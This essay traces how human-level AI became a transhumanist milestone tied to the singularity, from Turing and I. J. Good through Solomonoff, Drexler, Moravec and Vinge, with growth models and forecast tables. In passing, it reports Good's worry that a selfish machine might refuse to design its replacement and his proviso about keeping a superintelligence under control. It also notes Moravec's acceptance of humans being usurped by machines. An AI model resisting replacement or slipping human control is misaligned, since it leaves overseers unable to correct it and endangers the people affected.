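# Human-level artificial intelligence as a transhumanist milestone and its bearing on the singularity

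## What human-level AI and the singularity mean

Human-level artificial intelligence is AI that can do the intellectual work humans do, about as well as they do. The technological singularity is a hypothesised point at which technological change becomes so fast or so strange that earlier expectations fail. The claim connecting them is that a machine as good as humans at designing machines would improve itself or build a better successor, and that after some rounds of this, progress would be faster than the human pace. The statistician I. J. Good published this claim in 1965 under the name "intelligence explosion". It is still the usual reason for treating human-level AI as a milestone rather than another useful product.

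Transhumanists took up the claim early. Transhumanism is the view that humans may and should use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing, death and bounded intelligence. *The Transhumanist FAQ* (Bostrom 2003) defines it as both a movement that affirms "the possibility and desirability of fundamentally improving the human condition" and the study of what the necessary technologies promise and threaten. In *The Philosophy of Transhumanism*, More repeats his 1990 definition, which describes using science to carry the evolution of intelligent life beyond its present human form. Neither definition mentions AI. A person can want a longer life and a better memory but reject the singularity, and Bostrom noted that transhumanists differed widely in how likely they thought it was. Transhumanism is linked to the singularity by the further belief that machine researchers would deliver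 the desired technologies sooner than human ones.

### What counts as human level

Writers on the subject use at least four tests of human level, and different machines would pass them.

- Alan Turing proposed in 1950 that a machine passes if a questioner, exchanging typed messages with it and with a person, cannot tell which is which.
- Surveys of AI researchers ask about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.
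- OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI), the industry's usual name for human-level AI, as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.
- Models of AI progress often need only a machine that can do research. The Oxford philosopher Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, describes one such model, in which AI performs research and development as well as a human does.

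The meaning of a forecast such as "human-level AI by 2040" depends on the test used. A program might converse flawlessly but be unable to run an experiment. The HLMI test covers plumbing and nursing as well as mathematics, and it limits cost, so a machine that matched every worker at twice the wage would fail. The "most economically valuable work" test doesn't specify which work machines may still be unable to do. The research test matters most for the singularity because the feedback loop depends on machines that can improve AI. That loop might start years before machines can do every task, so a forecast of HLMI doesn't give the earliest date when the explosion could begin.

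The meaning of "human-level" also depends on which human sets the level. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher Chalmers (2010) defined three grades. His "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human, and his "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. Bostrom defined superintelligence as an intellect that can radically outperform the best human brains in practically every field, including social skills. He also distinguished a weak form, a human mind running on faster hardware, from a strong form that is qualitatively better, since speeding up a dog's brain does not produce a human one. The grades matter when people compare old predictions, because forecasts may refer to different grades. In the list of forecasts that Chalmers collected, the novelist Vernor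 Vinge gave a date for greater-than-human intelligence, while the inventor Ray Kurzweil gave one for human-level AI.

The meaning of "AGI" has drifted even further. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (September 2026), Musser found that AI reached AGI several years ago by some older definitions and has not yet reached it by others. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told him that generality and level are separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models (programs trained to predict the next word of a text) were general but barely articulate. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, has a different requirement, that a system learn far more from far less reading. Disputes about whether human-level AI has arrived are therefore partly about words, but two people who agreed on the research test could still disagree about what the same system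 can do.

Ben Goertzel, another AGI pioneer, told Musser that "the human level is an arbitrary point," and the argument for an intelligence explosion supports him in one respect. Chalmers observed that the recursive process could start with a system well below human level in most respects, provided it could design a better system, which could design a better one in turn. Humans serve as the reference point because they are the clearest known case of something able to build intelligence greater than its own, although even that remains a supposition until someone does it.

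### What counts as a singularity

The term "singularity" has had several meanings at once for most of its history. In a 2007 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky sorted them into three schools, each with a core claim and a stronger one.

Yudkowsky associated the first school, accelerating change, with Kurzweil. It holds that technology speeds up its own development, so the next few decades will bring more change than the last few did. In the strong version, change follows smooth curves, usually exponential ones, that can be used to predict the dates of future inventions. The second school, the event horizon, is Vinge's. It holds that once minds smarter than human ones exist, the future will differ in kind from anything people have known. In the strong version, nobody can predict anything beyond that point, because knowing what a superhuman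 mind would do requires being as smart as it is. The third school, the intelligence explosion, is the view of Good and Yudkowsky himself. It holds that intelligence produces technology, and that technology that raises intelligence creates a feedback loop. In the strong version, each improvement triggers more than one further improvement on average, as in a nuclear chain reaction, and the process reaches superintelligence before physical limits stop it.

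Yudkowsky argued that the core claims support one another while the strong ones conflict. Extending today's hardware trends to 2099, for example, contradicts both the claim that the future beyond smarter-than-human AI is unpredictable and the claim that progress will speed up once machines do the work. Four years earlier, Bostrom had argued more narrowly that unpredictability is logically distinct from abruptness and needs its own argument. That seems right, since even a slow change can be unpredictable. A chess player can also expect to lose to a program without being able to predict its moves.

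A fourth sense of "singularity" comes from mathematics, where a function has a singularity at a point where its value goes to infinity. A growth model has a finite-time singularity if the quantity it describes goes to infinity at a definite date. Chalmers called this the very strict sense of the word, but he reserved "singularity" for the intelligence explosion itself, whether or not anything becomes infinite. Human-level AI bears most directly on the singularity in Chalmers's sense.

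### The argument step by step

Laid out so that a critic can say where it fails, the argument has four steps.

1. Human-level ability includes the ability to design AI.
2. People can copy software and run it faster, so the first AI researcher soon becomes a large and quick workforce.
3. More researchers and better researchers produce better AI.
4. The gain from each round outruns the rising difficulty of the next.

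If all four steps hold, progress accelerates. Step 1 is true by definition under the research test but doubtful under the conversation test. Step 2 is ordinary engineering, provided there is enough compute. Copying a program costs almost nothing, but every running copy needs compute, so the size of the workforce depends on how many chips there are and how efficiently the software uses them.

Step 3 does not distinguish between having more researchers and having better ones. Whole brain emulation, or uploading, which means running a detailed software copy of a particular brain, would increase their number but not their ability. Chalmers pointed out that emulating a brain more accurately does not make it more intelligent. He concluded that emulation alone would not lead beyond human level, though fast emulated researchers might find another method that did. He also noted that the argument needs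 only some capacity, such as programming ability, for which an increase brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to build systems with more of that capacity. Intelligence need not be a single measurable thing. The abilities people care about will then grow explosively only to the extent that they correlate with that capacity. He found such a correlation more plausible for the ability to do science than for the ability to be happy, which matters to transhumanists because they want both.

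Step 4 is the most disputed. Chalmers called his version the proportionality thesis: increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He considered it the most crucial assumption in the argument and gave an example of how it could fail, leaving self-improvement without an explosion. If a 10% gain in intelligence yields only a 5% gain in the next generation, 2.5% in the one after, and so on indefinitely, each generation is more intelligent than the last, but the total improvement never exceeds about 21%.

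Yudkowsky, who expects an intelligence explosion, named "returns on cognitive reinvestment" as the key issue in his paper *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. Those returns tend to fall as the easy ideas run out and new ones become harder to find, as in the rest of science. In the model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), each improvement in AI takes more research effort than the last, and only a large enough growth in research effort by machines overcomes this. In an interview with Wiblin (2026), Ord said self-improvement would probably not set off an intelligence explosion, though he put some stress on "probably". According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), AI researchers who answered a large survey gave a median probability of 20% to explosive growth two years after HLMI. The same paper calls the evidence on returns to software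 research inconclusive.

### The growth equation

The disagreement over step 4 comes down to the size of one number. Let $A$ be some measure of the capability of AI. A common model makes its rate of growth depend on its present level:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA^r$$

Here $k$ sets the pace at the start and $r$ sets the strength of the feedback. Doubling $A$ doubles the rate of progress if $r$ is 1, less than doubles it if $r$ is below 1, and more than doubles it if $r$ is above 1. The three cases below use $k = 1$ and a starting value of $A = 1$.

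| Time | $r = 0.5$ | $r = 1$ | $r = 2$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 2.10 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 2.24 | 2.69 | 100 |
| 1 | 2.25 | 2.72 | infinite |

The doubling times explain the last column. When $r$ is 2, the first doubling takes half a unit of time, the second a quarter and the third an eighth, so infinitely many doublings fit into one unit. When $r$ is 1, every doubling takes about 0.69 units, which is exponential growth. When $r$ is 0.5, the doublings get longer, from 0.83 to 1.17 to 1.66, and $A$ grows only as the square of time. Halfway to the singularity, the values in the three columns are still 1.56, 1.65 and 2, and an observer with noisy measurements could easily confuse them.

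For any $r$ above 1, the model reaches infinity at time $1/((r-1)kA_0^{\,r-1})$, where $A_0$ is the starting level. With the same starting values, that time is 1 for $r = 2$ and 10 for $r = 1.1$, so a small error in $r$ changes the date greatly. If improvements come at random moments, the date is uncertain even when $r$ is known exactly. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Singularity Has a Distribution* that randomness in such a model leaves the threshold at $r = 1$ but replaces the single date with a spread of possible dates.

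The exponent combines steps 2 to 4 of the argument into one number. Ord derives it from a standard economic model in which research output depends on the number of researchers raised to a power $\lambda$. This power accounts for people duplicating each other's work when they work at the same time, and $\beta$ measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If AI supplies all the researchers, their effective number is compute multiplied by $A$. With compute held fixed, the exponent on $A$ is $1 + \lambda - \beta$, so growth is faster than exponential exactly when $\lambda$ is larger than $\beta$.

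The literature uses the letter $r$ for two things. Ord uses it for the exponent. Economists who try to measure the feedback, and Li and colleagues after them, use it for the ratio $\lambda/\beta$, which they call returns to research. The exponent is above 1 exactly when the ratio is, so either one shows whether progress speeds up or fades, but they differ on how fast this happens. If $\lambda = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the ratio is 2 but the exponent is only 1.5. The model that began at 1 then reaches infinity at time 2, whereas using the ratio as the exponent would give time 1. Published estimates of $r$ are usually estimates of the ratio, so putting one into the equation above gives the wrong date.

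Hardly anyone expects an actual infinity, and Ord was not sure that anyone working in the field does. Researchers think such a model may fit well over a long range of capability and then break down, as exponential growth does when it meets a limit. The best-known case is world population. *Doomsday* (1960), by von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, fitted the growth equation to two millennia of population estimates and found that the curve went to infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. The best fit had an exponent of about 2. Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* reported that in 1994 there were still more people alive than the curve required. But growth began to fall behind the curve at about that time, partly because birth rates were dropping, according to IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026). A month before the predicted date, Li and colleagues noted that the population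 remained finite. The equation had worked well for three decades, but nothing in the fit had shown when it would fail.

Growth can be explosive without reaching infinity in finite time, but this possibility does not appear in the usual models. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* defines an explosion as a sustained proportional rise in the growth rate, considers infinity in finite time as an alternative definition, and finds that the same condition produces both. Ord shows that the two coincide because the models make the rate of growth depend on a power of $A$. If the rate is instead $A \log A$, then $A$ eventually outgrows every exponential but stays finite at every date. Starting from 2, it reaches about 6.6 at time 1, 168 at time 2 and 1.1 million at time 3.

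Ord thinks the real process is more likely to be of this second kind, because designing and training a new AI system takes time. However large the improvement per round, only finitely many rounds fit before a given date unless the rounds shrink towards zero fast enough for their total length to be finite. He expects the time per round to reach a lower limit that no amount of intelligence can remove. Li and colleagues reached a matching result with delayed-feedback models, in which any fixed delay, however short, prevents growth from reaching infinity in finite time. In their deterministic version, with returns to research above 1, growth is still double-exponential. An intelligence explosion in Good's sense could therefore happen without a mathematical singularity.

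## 1950 to 1985: a machine that designs better machines

Fifteen years before Good's 1965 paper, Alan Turing estimated when machines would converse like humans. His *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) describes a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and tries to tell which is which, while the man tries to mislead the interrogator. A machine then takes the man's place. Turing expected that in about fifty years people could program computers with a storage capacity of about $10^9$ binary digits to play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes.

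That standard is weaker than being indistinguishable from a person. An interrogator guessing at random would be right half the time, so Turing's machine could pass even if interrogators identified it fairly often. He hoped that machines would eventually compete with people in all purely intellectual fields, but he gave no date.

Turing thought the main obstacle was programming, not hardware. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and at that rate some sixty people working for fifty years might finish the work if they discarded nothing. He preferred to write a program resembling a child's mind and then educate it. The storage he asked for, $10^9$ binary digits or 125 megabytes, arrived on time, and an ordinary personal computer in 2000 had far more than that on its disk.

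Turing also came close to the idea of self-improvement. He thought a machine might help write its own programs and modify them after observing the results. He also compared minds to atomic piles. In a pile below critical size, the disturbance from an incoming neutron dies away, while in a larger one it can grow until it destroys the pile. Turing suggested that most human minds produce, on average, less than one new idea for each idea they receive, but that a few are "supercritical", and he asked whether a machine could be too. The arithmetic is the same as in Yudkowsky's chain reaction, except that ideas multiply within one mind. Turing did not extend it to a succession of machines or claim that the analogy was a convincing argument.

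In a 1951 talk for the BBC radio programme *The '51 Society*, published as *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, Turing said that once machines began to think, they would soon outstrip human powers.

### What von Neumann is supposed to have said

The word "singularity" entered the subject separately, through an obituary of the mathematician John von Neumann. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, his friend Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about accelerating technological progress and changes in the way people live. Ulam wrote that these seemed to lead towards "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not continue in its familiar form.

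Ulam claimed much less here than Good did, though people often cite the passage as the first statement of the technological singularity. The words are Ulam's summary of a conversation, and he did not specify which speaker had the thought. The passage gives no date or mechanism for the event and does not mention machine intelligence. Of Yudkowsky's three schools, it fits accelerating change and the event horizon but not the intelligence explosion. In mathematics, an "essential singularity" is a point near which a function comes arbitrarily close to every possible value, rather than simply going to infinity, so the phrase does not have to mean infinite growth. Ulam did not explain whether he meant it technically.

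### Good's three versions

The mechanism came from Good, who had worked with Turing as a wartime codebreaker. In an IBM report, *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), he argued that once a machine was good enough, people could set it to designing a better one, and an "explosion" would clearly follow. He predicted that machines would take over all the problems of science and technology, and nobody would need to work. The outcome could be a Utopia or human extermination, depending on how the machines handled matters, so the important thing was to give them the aim of serving people.

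Three years later, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good described how people might build a machine that designs better machines. Evolution had taken billions of years to produce a baby, but human forms took up only about a million of those years. He inferred that the hard part was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with a baby's latent intelligence would cost many times more, and a "baby Newton" only a small percentage more than that. People could educate this machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Science would then develop explosively, by which he meant far faster than it ever had. He guessed that all this would happen in 1978.

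He considered the objection that a selfish machine might refuse to design its own replacement, and proposed letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger. He also wanted there to be only one such machine eventually, controlled by the United Nations, because several might come into conflict.

The best-known version is Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). It defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design better machines. The paper concludes that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind, and that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

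The proviso matters a great deal because Good expected the machine itself to supply the method of control, and people could rely on its advice only if it was already cooperative. In 1959 he had at least said that the machine's builders should give it the right aim.

Good opens the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, but he gave little argument for this. He thought the machine would give humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely, and that it might solve the problems created by "microbes and men" as well as the social problems that machines would bring. He also allowed that the human race might become redundant. Citing an estimate that the economist J. M. Keynes had been worth at least £100,000 million to the world, he suggested that the machine might be worth a million times as much, though he was unsure whether the value would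 be positive or negative. To show that survival depends on the machine, he would have needed to compare the danger of building it with the danger of going without it, and he quantified neither.

Good was more cautious about timing in 1965 than in 1962. He thought it "more probable than not" that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century and that it would be the last invention people needed to make. He expected it to use a very large artificial neural network, to learn partly through reward and punishment and to have high linguistic ability.

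### Starting the explosion from human level

Good's argument starts with a machine already far above human level, so the first improvement follows easily. Let $M$ be the best machine that human designers can build. If $M$ is a better designer than they are, and better machines are possible, then $M$ can design a machine better than itself. If $M$ is exactly as good a designer as they are, the best machine it can design is another $M$, and nothing improves. A machine only as able as an average person would be even less able to design a better one, because it took a whole field of specialists to design it.

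The argument can start from human-level machines only if they have some advantage over the people who built them. Copies of the machines could outnumber the human designers or think faster than them. Good relied on extra hardware instead. The science administrator B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it was easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that such a machine would be uneconomical, but he thought it "fairly probable" that one costing twice as much could be ultraintelligent.

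Good offered no calculation for that figure. The closest he came to a reason was the baby Newton example of 1962, which implies that if a genius needs only slightly more brain than anyone else, a little more hardware should add a lot of intelligence. This is plausible up to Newton's level, but there are no human examples beyond it. In a note to the 1962 essay, Good raised the possibility that a brain with more than a certain number of neurons might be impossible to organise, much as firms and countries can be too large. But he thought other factors better explained the limits of human intelligence, such as how large a head the body can carry.

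The second assumption is that machines can keep finding better designs. Even if $M$ builds a better machine, which then builds a better one still, the gains can shrink from round to round, as in Chalmers's example, and each round can take longer than the last. Good's "unquestionably" is therefore justified only if better designs exist, the latest machine can find them, and it finds them at least as quickly as its predecessor did.

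In 1962 he had treated part of this as an open question. He wrote that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, which would leave machines useful for storing and retrieving information but uninspired by gifted human standards. He considered it "odds on" that no such ceiling existed, but hoped that if one did, specially bred human geniuses might find a way through it. An editor added that some scientific problems might be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a very long time over them. This objection is separate from the ceiling, since a machine could be far more intelligent than any person and still take decades to make the next improvement.

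### Forecasts that came due

Other researchers shared Good's expectation of results soon. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965) that machines would be capable within twenty years of any work a man can do. Marvin Minsky of MIT wrote in *Computation: Finite and Infinite Machines* (1967) that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being in three to eight years, although the quotation's accuracy is disputed.

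| Forecast | What would exist | When |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Turing, 1950 | A program that interrogators identify correctly no more than 70% of the time | About 2000 |
| Good, 1962 | Machines that make science develop explosively | 1978 |
| Good, 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine | Probably by the end of the century |
| Simon, 1965 | Machines capable of any work a man can do | By 1985 |
| Minsky, 1967 | A substantial solution to the problem of AI | Within a generation |
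| Minsky, 1970 (disputed) | A machine with average human general intelligence | 1973 to 1978 |

The forecasts have different targets, and the more ambitious ones do not have later dates. For example, Good forecast an intelligence explosion for 1978, which is a more ambitious target than the machines Simon forecast for 1985.

The forecasters had seen programs do well on small, formal problems and expected the same methods to work on harder ones. In 1962 Good pointed to programs that played draughts and proved elementary theorems, and he expected work on AI to expand exponentially for about eight years. But search methods that worked on small puzzles faced far too many possibilities in large ones, and the programs lacked the background knowledge that people use without noticing. Good was also too optimistic about hardware. He was sure large computers would reach a billion pulses per second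 by 1980, but commercial processors didn't reach that rate until 2000.

Machines had also made little progress at improving themselves, the ability on which Good's argument most depends. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, reviewed the attempts. Simon and Allen Newell had failed to get their General Problem Solver, a first attempt at a general theory of AI, to improve its own methods. Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko had succeeded in several problem areas. Lenat could not get it to devise good rules of thumb for itself, but he was optimistic. Meanwhile, commercial success was drawing bright graduate students away from general theory and into expert systems, programs that depend on many facts about one field.

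### Solomonoff's milestones

Ray Solomonoff, who worked on the mathematics of machine learning, replaced the single date with a sequence of milestones and estimated the gaps between them. Milestone A was the 1956 Dartmouth summer meeting, where AI research began in earnest. The years in the last column below come from adding up his intervals, taking "a few years" as three.

| Milestone | What it requires | Interval | Implied years |
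| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B | A general theory of problem solving | 2 to 25 years after 1985 | 1987–2010 |
| C and D | Useful work on self-improvement; reading almost any English text and using what it contains | 5 to 10 years after B | 1992–2020 |
| E | Near-human problem solving in the fields the machine is designed for | A few years after C and D | 1995–2023 |
| F | The capacity of the whole computer science community | About 10 years after E | 2005–2033 |
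| G | Many times that capacity | About 11 years after F | 2016–2044 |

He considered B the critical bottleneck and thought it could take anywhere from 1 to 50 years, so the full range is wider than the table's. Separating E from F also addresses a difficulty Good had left, which is that one machine with human ability does not match the people who designed it, though ten thousand copies might. Solomonoff noted that the first very intelligent machine would be expensive to train and the next one cheap, because people could transfer the contents of the first machine's memory.

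### The arithmetic of faster researchers

The step from F to G resembles an explosion. A simple series, which is not in Solomonoff's paper, illustrates the idea. Suppose that researchers double the speed of computers with every two years of work, and that AI programs of human ability take over the job.

1. The programs double computer speed after two years.
2. They now run twice as fast themselves, so the next two years' worth of work takes one year.
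3. The doubling after that takes half a year, then a quarter, and so on.

Infinitely many doublings take a total of $2 + 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \dots = 4$ years. The tenth takes less than a day and a half, including the time to design and manufacture the new computers and move the programs onto them.

Solomonoff's own model has researchers who grow more numerous instead of faster, and it concerns the cost of computing. That cost was halving about every four years. Once the artificial research community was as large as the human one, he argued, there would be twice as many researchers and the halving time would fall to two years. Let $c$ be the size of the whole community, with the human one counted as 1, and let $x$ be the computing power that a dollar buys, also 1 at the start. Then

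$$\frac{dc}{dt} = Rx, \qquad \frac{d\ln x}{dt} = ac.$$

The first equation describes buying researchers. $R$ is yearly spending, measured as the share of a human-sized community that it would buy at starting prices. The second makes the percentage rate of improvement in computing proportional to the number of researchers. The constant $a$ is $(\ln 2)/4$, or about 0.173, which gives one doubling every four years when $c$ stays at 1. Combining the equations eliminates $x$:

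$$\frac{dc}{dt} = R + \frac{a}{2}(c^2 - 1).$$

When $c$ is large, the right-hand side is close to $\tfrac{a}{2}c^2$, as in the growth equation with an exponent of 2. The community therefore becomes infinite at a definite date for any positive spending. Solomonoff calculated that this takes 4.62 years for $R = 1$, 11.11 years for $R = 0.1$ and 21.51 years for $R = 0.01$, so cutting the budget a hundredfold delays it by only about 17 years. (Solving the equation exactly gives 4.52, 11.00 and 21.38 years.)

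To estimate a date for the infinity, he guessed that hardware with the computing power of a human brain cost $10 million in 1985, so ten thousand such machines would cost $100 billion. If the cost halved every four years, it would fall to about $100 million by 2025. Spending $10 million a year from then on gives $R = 0.1$ and puts the infinity in 2036.

Solomonoff did not expect an infinity. He wrote that such results in science usually mean that the equations stop being valid near that point. But he thought the community would very likely grow at least 100-fold in those 11 years, which was his Milestone G. Given the exact solution for $R = 0.1$, this estimate looks much less cautious than it sounds.

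| Size of community | Years from start | Time for computing cost to halve |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 4 years |
| 2 | 5.3 | 2 years |
| 10 | 9.8 | 5 months |
| 100 | 10.9 | 2 weeks |
| Infinite | 11.0 | None |

The community reaches the factor of 100 only about six weeks before it would become infinite, and by then the cost of computing must halve every two weeks. Anyone who doubts the equations near that point therefore has reason to doubt the factor of 100 by that date.

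Solomonoff added that his hardware estimate might be too low by a factor of 3 to 10, which would mean a delay of roughly 6 to 13 years at the old rate of halving. But he also thought he had overestimated the machine size needed to match the research community by at least as much, because parts of one large machine can share everything they know, while human scientists have to talk to one another.

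The model also leaves out several things that affect the result:

- **Harder discoveries.** The constant $a$ never falls, so a researcher adds the same percentage improvement however many ideas others have already used up. In the terms of Ord's equation, $\lambda$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.
- **Building time.** Money turns into working researchers immediately, and so does each improvement in hardware.
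- **Physical work.** New chips need experiments and factories, which do not speed up just because more researchers are waiting for them.
- **New technologies.** Cheaper computing had come from valves, transistors and integrated circuits in turn. Solomonoff could see several successors coming, but for those beyond them he admitted to "a faith based on performance of the past".
- **Better software.** Each machine needs the same computing power throughout and stays at human level, so the equations describe a larger workforce and not a more intelligent one.
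- **Rising investment.** Spending stays the same even as each dollar buys far more research.

Better software and rising investment would bring the date forward. Building time would push it back, and by Ord's argument about the time per round, even a modest amount stops computer speed from reaching infinity. If every doubling in the simple series takes an extra three months for manufacturing, the first three finish after 2.25, 3.5 and 4.25 years. At the four-year mark, when the original series reaches infinity, computers are only four times as fast as at the start. The time per doubling then approaches three months, so progress is still extremely fast, but the doublings no longer keep accelerating. Harder discoveries can have a larger effect, because they can slow progress down even with all the extra researchers.

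## 1986 to 2003: why transhumanists made human-level AI a threshold

Good and Solomonoff wrote about machines and the science that machines might do. Transhumanists also wanted to change people, and two books connected that aim with machine intelligence. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer K. Eric Drexler presented machine intelligence as a faster way to design everything else. The roboticist Hans Moravec argued in *Mind Children* (1988) that people would have to become machine intelligences themselves to keep up.

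### AI as the researcher

Drexler wrote mainly about nanotechnology, by which he meant building with machines the size of molecules. He expected such machines to repair cells from the inside, which could reverse ageing and perhaps revive people whose bodies had been frozen after death. Designing them would take enormous engineering effort, and he expected AI to do much of it. He distinguished "technical AI", which solves engineering problems, from "social AI", which converses well enough to pass Turing's test, and argued that automated engineering needs only the technical kind. He also thought that a brain-like computer made of molecular parts could think roughly a million times faster than a person, completing a year of thought in about 32 seconds.

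Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, extended the argument to almost everything transhumanists wanted. He thought a superintelligence would quickly develop any technology people could then foresee, including Drexler's molecular manufacturing. The results he listed were an end to ageing and disease, uploading, the revival of frozen patients, fine control of mood and motivation, and space travel. Anyone who wanted one of these therefore had a reason to want AI first, even if they had no interest in AI itself.

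This reason depends on the assumption that a shortage of thinking is holding back the other technologies. Drexler's 32 seconds include time for thinking but not for experiments, and a trial of a treatment for ageing may have to last long enough for the patients to age. Bostrom's list also depends heavily on molecular manufacturing, which nobody had achieved.

The list describes what a superintelligence could do, so human-level AI matters only if superintelligence follows soon after. Bostrom thought it might. Getting from 2003 to human-level AI seemed to him much harder than getting from there to superintelligence, and he allowed that the last step could take days rather than years. He cited easy copying and self-improvement, which help explain why progress might be fast after human level but don't show how hard that step is. Human-level AI became the threshold because transhumanists thought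 it was the last hard problem humans would have to solve themselves.

### Moving a mind into a machine

Moravec worked on robots at Carnegie Mellon University and wanted a way for living people to share the machines' advantages. *After Life* (Moravec, 1989), adapted from his book, describes an operation on a patient who stays awake throughout.

1. A robot surgeon scans the outermost layer of the brain and writes a program that simulates it.
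2. The surgeon compares the program's signals with those of the real tissue and corrects the program until they nearly match.
3. The patient presses a button that lets the program's output replace the tissue's, and should notice no difference.
4. The surgeon makes the replacement permanent, removes the tissue and starts on the next layer.
5. Once the skull is empty, the surgeon connects the finished simulation to a new body.

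The patient could then think a thousand times faster, keep backup copies in case of accidents and travel between planets as a laser signal.

The operation needs a computer powerful enough to run a human mind and a surgeon who understands the brain far better than any neuroscientist does. Human-level AI would help provide both. It would also show that human-level thinking can run on something other than a brain, which gave transhumanists another reason to regard it as a milestone.

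But an AI that matched people at every intellectual task would not show someone hoping to be uploaded whether a copy of them would be conscious, or whether it would be them. The button doesn't settle these questions either. If the program reproduces the tissue's signals exactly, the patient will report no difference even if their experience has changed, because the report depends on those signals. Chalmers later defended gradual replacement as the most promising form of uploading, arguing that it is hard to believe consciousness would fade or vanish while the person went on thinking normally.

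Copying offered a way for a person to avoid death, but Moravec did not expect the original person to remain distinct for long. Copies could lead separate lives and merge their memories afterwards, and different people could merge theirs too. In the long run, he thought, a person would mostly remember other people's experiences, and individuals would no longer have fixed boundaries.

### Enhanced or left behind

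Moravec's case for uploading was also about status. He thought a long life would lose much of its point if people had to spend it listening to machines explain their discoveries in "baby-talk". Genetic engineering would not help enough, he argued, because neurons switch fewer than a thousand times a second and computer components switch billions of times. He called a genetically engineered superhuman "a second-rate kind of robot". Transplanting a brain into a robot body would not make the brain more intelligent. If machines were going to pass human level, people who wanted to remain participants would need to upload by the time AI reached that level.

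Yet in *Mind Children* Moravec also described a human race "usurped by its own artificial progeny", and he did not regard this as a disaster. He thought culture had long been taking over from genes, and that intelligent machines could carry culture on without human biology. People who want to survive have a deadline to meet, unlike those who think of the machines as descendants.

The deadline for uploading conflicts with the hope that AI will invent it, because uploading would then arrive after the machines that people are trying to keep up with. If superintelligence followed human-level AI within days, hardly anyone could upload in time. People would then depend on the machines to help them, so the first superintelligence's goals would matter more than how soon it arrived.

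### What the movement put in writing

Max More and Tom Morrow founded the magazine *Extropy* in 1988, and the Extropians became the best-known organised transhumanists of the 1990s. They used "extropy" as the opposite of entropy, to mean a system's intelligence, order, vitality and capacity to improve. Their principles included boundless expansion, self-transformation and intelligent technology. In the dialogue *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* (More and Kurzweil, 2002), More said his ideas began with a sense of how limited people are in wisdom, emotional development, senses and bodies, limits for which AI was one of several possible remedies.

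The *Transhumanist Declaration*, which More, Bostrom and others drew up in 1998, has the same emphasis. It foresees the redesign of the human condition, including ageing and the limits on "human and artificial intellects", and it counts the well-being of artificial minds alongside that of humans and animals. But it sets no date and doesn't say that AI must come first. *The Transhumanist FAQ* names rapidly self-enhancing, greater-than-human intelligence as the most likely cause of a singularity. Treating human-level AI as the threshold still required a separate argument about the order in which technologies would arrive. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge had published the most influential version of that argument in 1993.

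### Vinge's threshold is above human level

Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, a talk for a symposium that NASA sponsored, argued that technology would soon create greater-than-human intelligence. He described four ways it could happen:

- Researchers build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks, together with their users, "wake up" as a superhuman entity.
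- Links between people and computers become so close that the users count as superhuman.
- Biologists find ways to improve the natural human intellect.

The first three depend on computer hardware, and Vinge expected the event within thirty years because hardware was improving steadily. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been promising things "within thirty years" for thirty years, so Vinge gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. The forecast, which is still open, requires superhuman intelligence from any of the four routes, so human-level AI alone would not satisfy it.

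Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity. Without it, he expected a glut of technical riches that people never properly absorbed. He linked human-level AI to this threshold in a parenthetical remark, saying there is "little doubt" that if people can build a machine that equals a human, they can build more intelligent ones shortly afterwards. He gave no argument for this there. Later in the essay he distinguished between weak and strong forms of superhuman intelligence, as Bostrom also did. This distinction supports his claim only for the weak form, which is merely faster and so follows from human-level AI as soon as faster hardware exists. The strong form does not follow, yet Vinge said that the best guesses about life after the singularity come from thinking about it. Fast human-level researchers might discover how to build the strong form, but the essay doesn't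 show that they would.

He expected faster progress by analogy with evolution. Most animals adapt no faster than natural selection allows, but humans can try out possibilities in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. He thought machines that ran such simulations at much higher speeds would bring another change as large, and would produce, among other things, even more intelligent machines.

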